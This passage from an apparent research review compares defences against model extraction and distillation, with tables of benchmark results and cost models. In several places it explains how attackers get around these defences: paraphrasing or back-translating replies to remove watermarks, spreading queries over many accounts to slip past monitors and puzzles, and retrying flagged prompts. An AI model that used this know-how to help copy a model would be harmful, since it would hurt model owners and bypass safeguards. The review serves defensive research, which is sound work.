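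Against the naive attacker, antidistillation sampling lowers the copy's accuracy by 23 points and the target's by five, a trade-off many owners would accept. Against the adaptive attacker, it lowers both by five points. The blend does slightly better here, lowering the copy's accuracy by seven points and the target's by about six. On MATH, both defences reduced the copy's accuracy from 15% to 9% against the naive attacker, but only to 13% against the adaptive one.

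The blend also left the reasoning easier to follow. A language model rated the traces from 1 to 5 for whether a reader could check each step, and gave the blend more high scores than antidistillation sampling on both sets of problems. A person who rated 30 traces without knowing their source largely agreed. The blend was less sensitive to the choice of stand-in, too. When the researchers switched to a smaller stand-in without changing the settings, antidistillation sampling reduced the target's accuracy to 21%, while the blend left it at 78%. Retuning antidistillation sampling fixed this, but an owner would have to notice the drop in accuracy before customers did.

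Allouah and colleagues' adaptive attacker is weak because it sends no extra queries and rewrites nothing, so a more determined attacker could recover more. *DistillGuard*, which tested only naive attackers, likewise treats its measurements as upper limits on protection. Real developers also continue training after distillation, often with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths and concluded that this further training easily defeats such defences.

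On problems like those in GSM8K, withholding the reasoning gives an attacker far less than distorting it. A small Llama model trained on distorted reasoning still solved about half of the problems, which makes the copy well worth stealing. The same model solved only 3.4% when it learned from final answers alone, although those answers came from different target models. *DistillGuard* warns that attackers could regain some of the missing ability by using correct final answers to train a copy's own reasoning. Honest customers also lose the steps they need to check an answer, and they have no similar way to make up for the loss.

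## How do the kinds of defence compare when tested under the same conditions?

In their inventors' tests, DAWN identified every copy, and PRADA raised no false alarms on handwritten digits. An owner can't tell from these results which defence is better, because the two tests used different attacks and measured different things. Only a few studies have tested several defences under matched conditions, and their results are less encouraging than the inventors' own.

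### Why published results are hard to compare

In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers, the largest group of attacks. They sorted the papers by the attacker's data, the detail in the target's answers and whether the copy had the target's architecture. This gives 24 scenarios, and they consider a comparison fair only within the same scenario. No scenario contained more than 11 papers, and a quarter had none.

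The 47 papers also share no single measure of success. Twelve report how often adversarial examples made with the copy also fool the target, but the largest change allowed to an image ranges from 0.01 to 0.9 across these papers. Larger changes fool a model more easily, so this limit can affect the score more than the method of stealing does.

Results on the same dataset can still be hard to compare, because query budgets and target accuracy vary. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 82% to 96% accuracy, using budgets from 1,000 to 30 million queries. A copy with 80% accuracy is nearly as good as the least accurate of these targets but far worse than the most accurate.

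The two tables in the 2023 survey by Oliynyk and colleagues show how few combinations of attack and defence anyone had tried:

| Table | Possible pairings | Pairings with an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive defences | 168 | 42 |
| Proactive defences | 285 | 42 |

More than four in five pairings are empty, and about a fifth of the entries record a claim or a guess instead of an experiment.

The survey's warning that results may depend on who ran the test seems justified. In the reactive table, 30 of the 42 results come from the paper that proposed the defence, and 29 of those are successes. The other 12 come from other papers, and at most four of them are successes. The inventors of a defence know how to tune it, while the inventors of an attack have a reason to pick defences they can beat, so neither group gives a neutral estimate. The survey notes that nobody had broken any of the newer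 monitors, but hardly anyone except their inventors had tested them.

Studies also differ in how capable they assume the attacker to be. *Antidistillation is Cheap* observes that most anti-distillation research assumes a naive attacker. Allouah and colleagues want anyone proposing a new defence to state which adaptive attacker it should withstand.

### 540 copies of three image classifiers

*Attackers Can Do Better* avoids many of these problems by changing one condition at a time. The researchers trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers and attacked each in 180 ways. They varied the copy's architecture, the source of the images, the method of choosing queries and the number of queries, from 1,000 to 45,000. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, a similar collection or an image generator. The attacker saw only the classifier's labels.

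Two of the targets were ResNet-34s, one trained from random weights and the other from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Comparing them is a cleaner test of training from scratch than the earlier experiment, which also changed the architecture.

| Target | Target's accuracy | Pretrained copy, genuine images: accuracy | Pretrained copy, genuine images: fidelity | Copy trained from scratch, generated images: fidelity |
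|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 93.6% | 96.7% | 93.5% | 68.3% |
| Pretrained | 97.1% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 51.0% |

Training the target from scratch lowered the fidelity of the pretrained copy by about three points but did not affect its accuracy. The copy was three points more accurate than the target because the attacker used pretraining and the owner did not. When the attacker also trained from scratch and used generated images, the target trained from scratch was easier to copy than the pretrained one. An owner who follows the selection guide's advice on this point could therefore end up with a worse model and no protection.

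The researchers also tested two defences that distort inputs or answers. One adds noise to the input, and the other takes a vote among slightly altered versions of it. When a service returns only labels, a defence can change the output only by replacing one label with another, so the researchers limited the changes to about 1% of the labels. In most cases the copy's performance fell by no more than 1%.

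They conclude that no current proactive defence protects an image classifier against attackers who use only labels. The experiment is too narrow to support that. It tested only two methods, one of them designed to resist adversarial examples, at a setting that left 99% of the answers unchanged. It did not include Bayesian active watermarking, which lowered a label-only attacker's score by about 11 points in its inventors' test. The result does show that an owner can't expect much protection from changing one label in a hundred.

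Monitors may also have less time to detect an attack than older studies suggest. The attacker used 10,000 generated images to make a copy with 78.5% accuracy, while earlier attacks of this kind needed millions of queries to reach that level. The researchers argue that a monitor would be unlikely to flag these images because they resemble what honest customers send, but they didn't test this with a monitor.

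### Ten defences for language models

Liu and colleagues published a similar comparison for language models in October 2026, covering six distillation attacks. Four take their prompts from a fixed pool, 80% of them real chat messages. The simplest of these four, SeqKD, trains the copy directly on the replies, while SODA, LoRD and GAD also use the copy's own attempts. Model Leeching puts prompts from the pool into templates and keeps only the answer from each reply. QEDKS starts with three prompts and generates the rest from templates and follow-up questions.

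The main tests allowed the attacker 1,000 queries. To compare the attacks, the researchers copied a Llama model with 70 billion parameters into one with eight billion. To compare the defences, they used Qwen models with 72 billion and seven billion parameters. They averaged accuracy over six sets of questions. They measured fidelity with BERTScore, which compares the meaning of the copy's replies with the target's. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and unrelated texts score about 0.

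No attack was best on every measure. SODA, SeqKD and Model Leeching all reached about 61% accuracy, but Model Leeching had the lowest fidelity, 0.07, because it discards the wording of the replies. QEDKS had the highest fidelity, 0.35, with 59% accuracy.

Liu and colleagues tested the defences against only SeqKD, SODA and QEDKS. Because the kinds of defence have different aims, the researchers judged each kind by its own measure and didn't combine the results into one ranking.

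| Defence | Measure | SeqKD | SODA | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD detector | Attack batches flagged | 0% | Same queries as SeqKD | 100% |
| PRADA | Attack batches flagged | 5% | Same queries as SeqKD | 0% |
| SEAT | Attack batches flagged | 5% | Same queries as SeqKD | 100% |
| Antidistillation sampling | Change in copy's accuracy | −0.8 points | +0.6 | −3.5 |
| DOGe | Change in copy's accuracy | −1.1 points | −0.2 | +0.4 |
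| Trace rewriting | Change in copy's accuracy | −0.3 points | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | p-value, unmarked → marked answers | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Radioactivity | p-value, unmarked → marked answers | 0.36 → 0.32 | 0.03 → 0.18 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ → 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| GINSEW | Signal strength | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| DuFFin | Agreement with target (other models: 28–71%) | 25% | 25% | 47% |

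**Query detection.** The MMD detector by Liu, Guo and Dong caught every pure attack in their own tests but missed every SeqKD batch in this benchmark. Two of them also worked on the benchmark, so the test isn't independent, though they did report this failure.

An owner can learn very little from the false positive rates, because the detectors were tested on only four honest batches. PRADA flagged one of the four (25%), and the other detectors flagged none. A detector that wrongly flags half of all honest batches would still have a 6% chance of flagging none of the four.

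Among the anti-distillation tests, only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had a clear effect. It lowered the copy's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8% and its fidelity from 0.14 to −0.07. The other changes, some of them increases, were about one point or less and could easily be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between attacks to how each one uses the replies, but the intensity of training may matter as much. SeqKD and SODA made one pass through 1,000 examples, or about 31 updates of the copy's weights. QEDKS made two passes with a learning rate at least ten times as high, so the replies and any damage in them had more influence on the copy.

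The test questions may also understate how much the defences protect. Five of the six question sets are multiple choice, so the copy only has to rate the options. Trace rewriting damaged the copy far more in its inventors' test on maths problems, where the copy must write out its reasoning.

**Provenance signals.** None of the three watermarks gave usable evidence. GINSEW, which hides a repeating pattern in the choice of words, produced scores of about 10⁻²⁰ or less whether or not the replies were watermarked.

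The radioactivity test failed in a more worrying way. For QEDKS, it gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ even when the copy had learned from unmarked replies, so an owner would have reported overwhelming evidence of a nonexistent watermark. For SODA, the unmarked copy would have failed a test at the usual 5% level and the marked copy would have passed.

DuFFin tested lineage by comparing each model's answers to 508 questions with the target's. It ranked a real copy above an unrelated model in only two of 12 pairings, while random guessing would average six. The highest score, 71%, went to a smaller Qwen model, which is a questionable example of an unrelated model because it comes from the target's own family. But a model from another developer, Mistral, also scored higher than two of the three copies.

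### When does rewriting count as evasion?

Liu and colleagues rewrote watermarked replies, either with a paraphrasing program called DIPPER or by translating them into French and back, before training a SeqKD copy on them.

A lower detector score after rewriting proves evasion only if the watermark had raised the score in the first place. GINSEW's watermark didn't raise it. A copy trained on unmarked replies scored 5.1 × 10⁻²¹, and one trained on marked replies scored 0.4 × 10⁻²¹. Back-translation lowered the score further, to 0.08 × 10⁻²¹, but this doesn't show that translation removed the signal, because there was no signal to remove. Antidistillation fingerprinting scored zero throughout, so its results can't show evasion either.

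The p-values from the radioactivity test at least changed in the expected order. The p-value fell from 0.90 to 0.31 when the replies carried the watermark, then rose to 0.53 after paraphrasing and 0.80 after back-translation. But 0.31 is too high to be convincing evidence of copying, so the attacker didn't need to rewrite the replies.

Rewriting also made the copy worse. Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity:

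| Mark in the replies | Not rewritten | Paraphrased | Back-translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprinting | 60.3%, 0.33 | 56.7%, 0.14 | 48.9%, 0.04 |
| GINSEW | 56.3%, 0.38 | 56.2%, 0.17 | 51.1%, 0.05 |
| Radioactivity | 58.1%, 0.38 | 56.1%, 0.17 | 48.6%, 0.09 |

Back-translation lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by 5 to 11 points, more than any of the anti-distillation defences did. Paraphrasing lowered it by at most 3.6 points. It also cut fidelity by more than half, but an attacker who wants a capable product can tolerate that loss.

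A better rewriting tool than DIPPER would probably do less damage. *Antidistillation is Cheap* treats DIPPER as the weaker of two adaptive attacks and uses a 14-billion-parameter language model for the stronger one.

### Protection and cost in the same test

*DistillGuard* measures how much a defence harms honest customers, which the benchmark by Liu and colleagues doesn't. It tests nine settings of four simple defences. The target was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the copy started from another Qwen model with seven billion. The attacker sent 10,000 prompts and trained the copy on the replies as received. The table gives scores on competition maths problems for the strongest setting of each defence.

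| Defence | Copy's score | Defended target's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Free paraphrasing by a second model | 69.4% | About 72% |
| Deliberately wrong replies to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | About 60% |
| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | About 68% |
| Final answer without the reasoning | 31.4% | 12.6% |

The first three defences hurt customers more than they hurt the attacker. When 30% of the service's replies were wrong, the copy scored higher than the service. Wrong replies did slightly lower the copy's conversation score, from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10.

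Removing the reasoning was the only defence that clearly worked, and it worked only for maths. On programming problems, the copy scored 93.9% with this defence and 91.5% without one. That difference is four problems out of 164, so it is probably noise. The defence showed no sign of protecting against copying on these problems, probably because a program contains its own solution steps.

The target's fall to 12.6% is odd, because deleting the reasoning from a finished reply should leave the final answer as correct as before. Either the target had to answer without working through the problem, or the deletion often damaged the answer. In both cases the copy learned from mostly wrong answers, which may explain part of its own low score. A provider that lets its model reason in private and then shows the answer shouldn't lose this accuracy, so *DistillGuard* probably overstates the accuracy lost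 by withholding reasoning and may overstate the protection too.

### From 1,000 queries to 151 million

Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba's campaign, about 151,000 times the benchmark's main budget of 1,000 replies. The benchmark's results may not hold at that scale. A watermark too faint to detect in a copy trained on 1,000 replies might be detectable in one trained on millions, and distorted reasoning might harm the copy more. But a larger collection also gives the attacker more good replies to choose from. The small tests can't show which effect is stronger.

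Liu and colleagues tried four of the attacks with 10,000 queries and no defences, and the copies got no better. SeqKD's copy was 60.7% accurate with 100 queries and 60.5% with 10,000, while the share of repeated phrases in its replies rose from 12% to 46%. Large campaigns could still be worthwhile, because the researchers kept the main training settings the same however many queries they used, whereas a company building a product would adjust them until the extra data helped.

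The flat result also raises doubts about what the defence tests measured. The paper doesn't report the smaller models' accuracy before they were trained on the target's replies. If a copy learned almost nothing from 1,000 replies, an anti-distillation defence had almost no learning to prevent, and the copy had little chance of inheriting a watermark.

Using open models lets researchers control every condition, but it makes the tests less like real attacks. In both language-model studies, the target and the copy came from the same model family and probably already had much in common. *DistillGuard* suggests that defences may work better when the two come from different developers, as they did in the campaigns against Claude. Those attackers also wanted skills such as tool use, which neither study tested. The benchmark's detectors had an easier task than a real monitor, because they saw batches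 that contained only attack queries.

Small tests are closer to a selective attack like the Shanghai Jiao Tong University project, which used about as many training examples as *DistillGuard*'s attacker collected. But the university's team picked its answers carefully, while *DistillGuard*'s attacker kept every answer it collected, so even with this few examples a real attacker could do better than the test suggests.

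## When is it better to wait and react than to protect in advance?

The comparative tests found weaknesses in monitors and in altered answers, so they don't settle which an owner should rely on. Waiting has fewer drawbacks than altering every answer if nobody attacks, but an owner who waits may react too late when an attack comes.

### The case for waiting

An owner who only monitors traffic can give honest customers exact answers. This is an advantage because none of the nine settings in *DistillGuard* combined strong protection with a small loss of quality. But a provider that only hides its model's reasoning may lose less quality. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest it may be better to let a monitor trigger a proactive defence than to apply it to everyone from the start.

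An owner who waits can also see whether attackers prefer direct accounts, cloud platforms or resellers before deciding which route to spend money on securing.

### A copy can't be recalled

Closing an attacker's account stops them from collecting more of the model's answers, but they can still train a copy on the answers they have already stored. If they then publish the copy's weights, anyone can download them, and the model's owner won't be able to get them all back.

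An alarm may therefore come too late to prevent much of the theft. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest activity OpenAI observed was in the first week of July. OpenAI disrupted the campaign, but the operators could still train on anything they had already extracted.

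In the 2025 talk *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy*, Asokan considers current methods of preventing or detecting extraction ineffective and recommends deterring thieves with watermarks and fingerprints instead. Deterrence would reduce the likelihood of an attack, but not the damage it causes.

### Comparing the expected costs

A simple calculation shows when each choice is cheaper. The values below are invented and cover one year.

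| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Honest queries | 1 billion |
| c | Cost of altering one answer, including business lost because of worse answers | $0.001 |
| A | Honest accounts | 100,000 |
| f | Share of honest accounts that the monitor wrongly flags | 1% |
| k | Cost of one false alarm | $100 |
| p | Probability of a serious attack | Varies |
| L | Loss from an attack that nobody hinders | $20 million |
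| s | Share of L that the owner still loses when answers are altered | 40% |
| d | Probability that the monitor detects the attack | 80% |
| m | Share of L already lost when the owner stops a detected attack | 50% |

The expected costs are

proactive: N·c + p·s·L

reactive: A·f·k + p·u·L, where u = (1 − d) + d·m

Here u is the share of the loss the owner should expect despite the monitor. It includes losses from attacks the monitor misses and from those it catches late, so u = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%.

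Altering the answers therefore costs $1 million plus $8 million × p. Monitoring costs $100,000 plus $12 million × p. The two are equal when

p = (N·c − A·f·k) / ((u − s)·L) = 0.9 / 4 = 22.5%

Waiting is cheaper than acting first unless the probability of an attack, p, exceeds that value. When p is under 1.25%, even the monitor costs more than it saves.

The result depends heavily on how much the attacker has gained by the time the owner reacts:

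| Loss suffered before a detected attack stops (m) | Expected share lost (u) | Acting first is cheaper when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | Never |
| 25% | 40% | Never |
| 50% | 60% | 22.5% |
| 75% | 80% | 11.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 7.5% |

In real attacks, m can fall almost anywhere in this range. In the VarDetect tests on a clothing classifier, blocked attackers who used unrelated photographs kept about 3% of the advantage over guessing that their copy would otherwise have had, while those who altered genuine images kept about 88%.

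The share s matters just as much. If an adaptive attacker gets around the altered answers and s rises to 60%, acting first is never cheaper than waiting at the original m of 50%.

The probability of attack differs greatly between owners. A small company with a 5% risk of attack would expect to pay $1.4 million for altered answers and $700,000 for monitoring. A leading language model developer should treat an attack as nearly certain, since Anthropic described campaigns by seven companies in 2026 alone. If the probability were 100%, altered answers would cost $9 million and monitoring $12.1 million.

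### Most alarms may be false

The calculation assumes that false alarms are cheap, which depends on how many there are. Suppose one request in 10,000 is extraction, and a detector catches 90% of those requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. Among 10 million requests, 1,000 are extraction and the detector flags 900 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 honest requests. The probability that a flagged request is extraction is

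900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 8%

About 11 of every 12 alarms are false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one honest request in 1,000, because attacks are so rare. Ignoring that rarity when judging an alarm is called the base-rate fallacy.

Catching every extraction request would raise the figure only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about break-ins to computer networks. In Axelsson's example, a small network logs a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion but raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. At one per 1,000, only 2% would be genuine, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to them. Erbacher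 (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem persisted more than 20 years later, and that people still had no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate must be.

### Judging an account over time

Extraction usually takes many requests, so the owner can wait for more evidence about the same account. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only extraction requests, and the detector still flags 90% of extraction requests and 0.1% of legitimate ones. The odds that an account is the attacker's start at 1 to 9,999. Each flagged request multiplies those odds by 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and each unflagged request multiplies them by 0.1 / 0.999, or about a tenth.

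| Result for the account's first requests | Probability that it belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| One flagged | 8% |
| One flagged, the next not | 0.9% |
| Two flagged in a row | 98.8% |
| Two flagged in a row, if an honest customer flagged once has a 10% chance of a second flag | 45% |

Two flags seem almost conclusive only if an honest customer's false alarms are independent of each other. Often they won't be, because a customer whose work involves unusual prompts will keep sending them. The last row shows how much this weakens the second flag.

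*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses this kind of running test to detect computers that probe a network for weak points. The test continues until there is enough evidence to classify a computer as either an attacker or an innocent user. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a computer protects more innocent users but gives an attacker more time.

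*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives a rule for the optimal time to wait after an alarm before acting. In its simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than common policies such as acting after a fixed number of alarms.

If the attacker uses thousands of accounts, the owner has to link them first and judge them as a group.

### Matching the response to the evidence

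An owner doesn't have to choose between ignoring an alarm and closing the account. Let q be the probability that a flagged account belongs to an attacker, G the loss that a response prevents if it does, and H the harm that the response causes if the customer is honest. The response is worth making when

q·G > (1 − q)·H, or q > H / (G + H)

Suppose closing an account prevents a $1,000 loss if the customer is an attacker and costs $500 if the customer is honest. Closing the account is then worthwhile only when q, the probability that the customer is an attacker, is above 33%. If hiding the model's reasoning from the account for an hour prevents a $300 loss when the customer is an attacker and costs $5 when the customer is honest, hiding it is worthwhile when q is above 1.6%.

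After one flag, when q is 8%, hiding the reasoning is expected to gain about $20, while closing the account is expected to lose about $380. Closing the account is the better choice only when q is above 41%. Weak evidence therefore justifies only a response that an honest customer can easily tolerate.

Some defences adjust their response automatically. Oliynyk and colleagues describe one by Dziedzic and colleagues that makes a customer's computer solve a puzzle before receiving an answer. The puzzle gets harder as the customer's queries extract more information from the model. Another, MDP, adds noise to the answers and adjusts the amount when a monitor flags a possible attack.

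Attackers may soon notice a mild response. According to the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese developers check the quality of the answers they collect for signs of such countermeasures.

### Two economic models that favour waiting

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) challenges security experts' usual advice to act before an attack, using a model of repeated attacks on a company.

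The company's system is a network of steps an attacker can take, and an attack is a path through it. For model stealing, the steps might include opening an account directly or buying access from a reseller. In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget B among the steps, the attacker sees the division and chooses a path, and the defender then learns which path it was. If the defender spends d on a step, using that step costs the attacker d/w, where w is larger for steps that are harder to defend.

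The reactive defender starts out knowing nothing about the system and gradually moves money to the steps that attackers have used:

share of budget for a step ∝ β^(−n/w)

Here n is the number of attacks so far that used the step, and a step that no attack has used gets no money. The parameter β, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the money moves. With β fixed at 0.8 and w = 1, three attacks through resellers and one through a cloud platform would give resellers 61% of the budget and the cloud platform 39%.

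Barth and colleagues compared this defender with one who knows the whole system in advance but must choose a single division of the budget and keep it. They proved that after T attacks on a system with K steps, the attacker's average profit is higher against the reactive defender by at most

B·√(ln K / 2T) + B·(ln K + v) / T

where v is the average of 1/w. This limit shrinks towards zero as T grows, so in the long run the reactive defender does almost as well as the best fixed plan.

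The reactive defender can even do better than a proactive one who misjudges what attackers want, because the reactive defender learns this from the attacks. Suppose there are ten equally defensible targets and only one is valuable. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one must spread the budget evenly, and the attacker's return is then ten times what it would be against a defender who knew.

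In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) also found that waiting can be rational. Their defender faces 25 possible threats, and the attacker always uses the cheapest one still open, provided it is profitable. The defender knows what each defence costs but can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. The table compares the return on security spending for a defender who must buy every defence at the start with the return for one who can add more after each attack.

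| Uncertainty about attack costs (σ) | Everything bought at the start: defences; rounds with an attack; return | More added after attacks: initial defences; rounds with an attack; return |
|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 11; 0%; 51.5% | 11; 0%; 51.5% |
| Moderate (1) | 12; 2.4%; 31.2% | 9; 6.1%; 52.8% |
| High (4) | 0; 100%; none | 7; 15.7%; 35.2% |
| Very high (8) | 0; 100%; none | 3; 32.7%; 18.9% |

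At moderate uncertainty, a defender who can wait suffers more attacks but earns a higher return than one who can't, because they spend less on defences against attacks that never happen. At high uncertainty, a defender who can't wait does best to buy no defences.

Böhme and Moore illustrate the model with British payment cards. After banks began requiring PINs in shops, fraud there fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Extraction campaigns follow a similar pattern, with the joint advisory describing systems that switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one.

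### Does a stolen model leave a next round?

Both models assume that the defender survives each attack and learns from it. In Böhme and Moore's example, each attack costs the defender $25,000, or 2.5% of the value of a $1 million asset. Barth and colleagues state that they assume no single attack is catastrophic, and that reactive defence suits catastrophic attacks poorly because there is no "next round".

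Their formula sets a tighter limit on the attacker's extra profit as attacks are repeated. With ten steps and w = 1, the limit is 67% of the defender's budget after ten attacks and 14% after 100. After one attack it is more than four times the budget, so it guarantees nothing. If an owner's main asset is one small classifier that an attacker can copy in a single campaign, neither model justifies waiting.

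A large language model developer is in a different position, because it releases new models and the same attackers come back for them. A copy of an old model also loses value as better ones appear. Extraction therefore looks more like a series of limited losses, and the developer can improve its defence with experience. After months of campaigns, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. A reduction of that size would still leave 1.5 to 15 million exchanges from a campaign as large as Alibaba's, and Alibaba would keep the answers it already has.

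Even for this developer, two other assumptions hold only in part. Barth and colleagues assume that the defender can move its budget freely. A company can reassign staff from monitoring to identity checks within days, but it can't add a training-time defence without retraining the model. Böhme and Moore found that when defences need a large initial investment, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start, even if it could wait.

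Waiting to react also requires that the defender can see the attacks. When SenseTime bought logs of real users' conversations with Claude, there was nothing for a monitor to detect, so a defender who spends only where attacks have been visible would spend nothing to prevent such purchases.

Böhme and Moore also leave out harm to anyone but the defender. Anthropic argues that distillation lets developers copy a model's capabilities without building equally strong safeguards. If so, the owner's L excludes the part of the damage that falls on the public, and an owner who minimises only their own costs will wait longer than is good for everyone else.

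## Do several defences together protect better than one?

An owner who doesn't fully trust any single defence can use several. Oliynyk and colleagues write in their 2023 guide that a combination "could lead to a better protection level", but they don't say how much better or how much honest customers would be affected. Both depend largely on whether every defence covers all the traffic or one acts only when another raises an alarm.

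### Altering some answers or all of them

Suppose a detector catches 80% of extraction traffic, and altering an answer removes 70% of its value for training a copy. If the owner alters only the answers to flagged requests, the attacker gets the full value of the 20% that the detector misses and 30% of the value of the rest:

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44

So 44% of the value still leaks. The table compares this with other ways of using the same two defences, assuming the detector also wrongly flags 1% of honest requests.

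| What the owner does | Value that leaks | Effect on honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Alters only flagged answers | 44% | 1% of answers are worse |
| Alters every answer | 30% | All answers are worse |
| Refuses flagged requests | 20% | 1% of requests get no answer |
| Refuses flagged requests and alters all other answers | 6% | 1% get no answer, and the other answers are worse |

If a detector catches a share d of the thief's traffic and altering an answer removes a share r of its value to the thief, altering only flagged answers leaks 1 − d·r of that value. Altering every answer leaks 1 − r, so it protects the model at least as well. The advantage of altering only flagged answers is that honest customers get exact answers 99% of the time.

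The better protection in the last row depends on the assumption that altering spoils the missed traffic as much as the rest. That assumption fails when both defences work only against unfamiliar inputs, as many defences for classifiers do. If the missed 20% consists of genuine inputs, the leak stays at 20% even with both defences in place.

### Detectors that trigger noise or false answers

Differential privacy limits what an answer can reveal by adding random noise. A number called the privacy budget sets the amount, and in the most common version halving the budget doubles the noise. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) reports that models remained open to extraction despite differential privacy and monitoring, and proposes combining the two. A monitor estimates how far extraction has progressed, and the owner adds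 more noise as the estimate rises. Customers get nearly exact answers while the estimate is low. But if the monitor judges all traffic together, every customer gets noisier answers during an attack.

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) instead proposes giving false answers to suspicious queries. Its detector uses the classifier's confidence. Let m be the highest probability that the classifier f gives to any class for a picture x. A low m suggests that x is unlike the training data, as most attackers' pictures are. To make m lower on such pictures, the owner trains f to give every class equal probability on a collection of unrelated pictures.

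The owner also trains a second network, g, to give wrong answers. The customer receives a blend of the two:

answer = (1 − α) · f(x) + α · g(x), where α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000 · (m − τ)))

The threshold τ sets what counts as familiar, and the factor of 1,000 makes the blend act almost like a switch. With τ at 0.90, a picture with m = 0.91 gets an α below 0.0001, so the customer sees the true answer, while a picture with m = 0.89 gets an α above 0.9999, so the customer sees the false one.

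Kariyappa and Qureshi tested this on a classifier of 17 kinds of flower, against an attacker who could send it up to 50,000 general photographs. With the target's accuracy at about 91% under both defences, the copy reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. Guessing would give about 6%. The target scored 98.2% without a defence, so honest customers lost about seven points of accuracy at this setting. The loss below 0.5% reported in the paper's summary goes with a smaller reduction in the copy's accuracy, of up to 40%.

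Training only on labels doesn't help this attacker, because the top class the defence returns is also false. It did help an attacker who altered genuine pictures, and against that attack the defence was at best slightly better than prediction poisoning. The detector checks each query separately, so spreading queries over thousands of accounts gives the attacker no advantage.

Attackers might still tell true answers from false ones by their confidence, since only confident answers come from f. Kariyappa and Qureshi suggest adjusting the two networks so that their confidence looks the same, but they don't report testing this. The adjustment would also remove a useful warning, because an honest customer with an unusual picture would get a wrong answer that looks as certain as a right one.

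### Puzzles that get harder for attackers

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes a defence that leaves every answer exact but makes suspicious customers' computers do extra work to receive it. Before releasing an answer, the service sends the customer's computer a string of characters. The computer must find an ending for the string that makes the hash of the whole text start with k zeros in binary. This takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, while the service can check the solution by computing one hash.

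The owner sets the difficulty in four steps:

1. The owner trains many models on their own data, 50 for CIFAR-10 and 250 for handwritten digits, and lets them vote on each query. An answer on which the models agree reveals little about the training data, and one on which they disagree reveals more. A formula from differential privacy turns the votes into a cost.
2. The service adds up the costs of each customer's queries.
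3. It compares the total with what an honest customer would have reached after the same number of queries. The gap is x.
4. It chooses a puzzle that should take a time proportional to aˣ, with a = 1.0075 in the tests.

These are the times for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 95.6% accuracy:

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without → with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 9,000 | 2.5 → 3.0 minutes | 65.7% |
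| Attacker with pictures from another collection | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes → 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| The same attacker with a larger budget | 30,000 | 8.2 minutes → 24 hours | 87.8% |
| Attacker who generates all the pictures | 20 million | 3.7 → 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with genuine pictures, some left unlabelled | 8,000 | 2.2 → 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |

The puzzles slowed one attacker more than 160-fold and honest customers by less than a quarter. But they barely slowed the attacker in the last row, who made the best copy, because that attacker sent genuine pictures, which look like honest traffic. Even the 24 hours are a weak deterrent when the model was expensive to build, because an attacker can share the puzzles among 24 computers and finish in about an hour.

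The method also keeps a separate total for each account. On CIFAR-10, the attacker with foreign pictures accumulated about 3.3 units of cost per query and an honest customer about 2.8. After five queries the totals are roughly 16 and 14, so an attacker who spread queries across 20,000 accounts would never face a hard puzzle. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest basing the puzzle's difficulty on each query's cost instead, but leave testing this to future work. The method would be hard to use with a large language model because measuring the cost requires dozens of extra models.

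### When attackers can tell which answers are altered

The 44% in the earlier example assumes that the attacker trains on every answer as it arrives. An attacker who recognises altered answers can discard any that would harm the copy. More importantly, the attacker also learns which requests the detector flagged and can try those again. If the detector catches each attempt with the same 80% probability, independently of earlier ones, the leak grows quickly:

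| Attempts allowed per prompt | Value that leaks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 55% |
| 3 | 64% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 92% |

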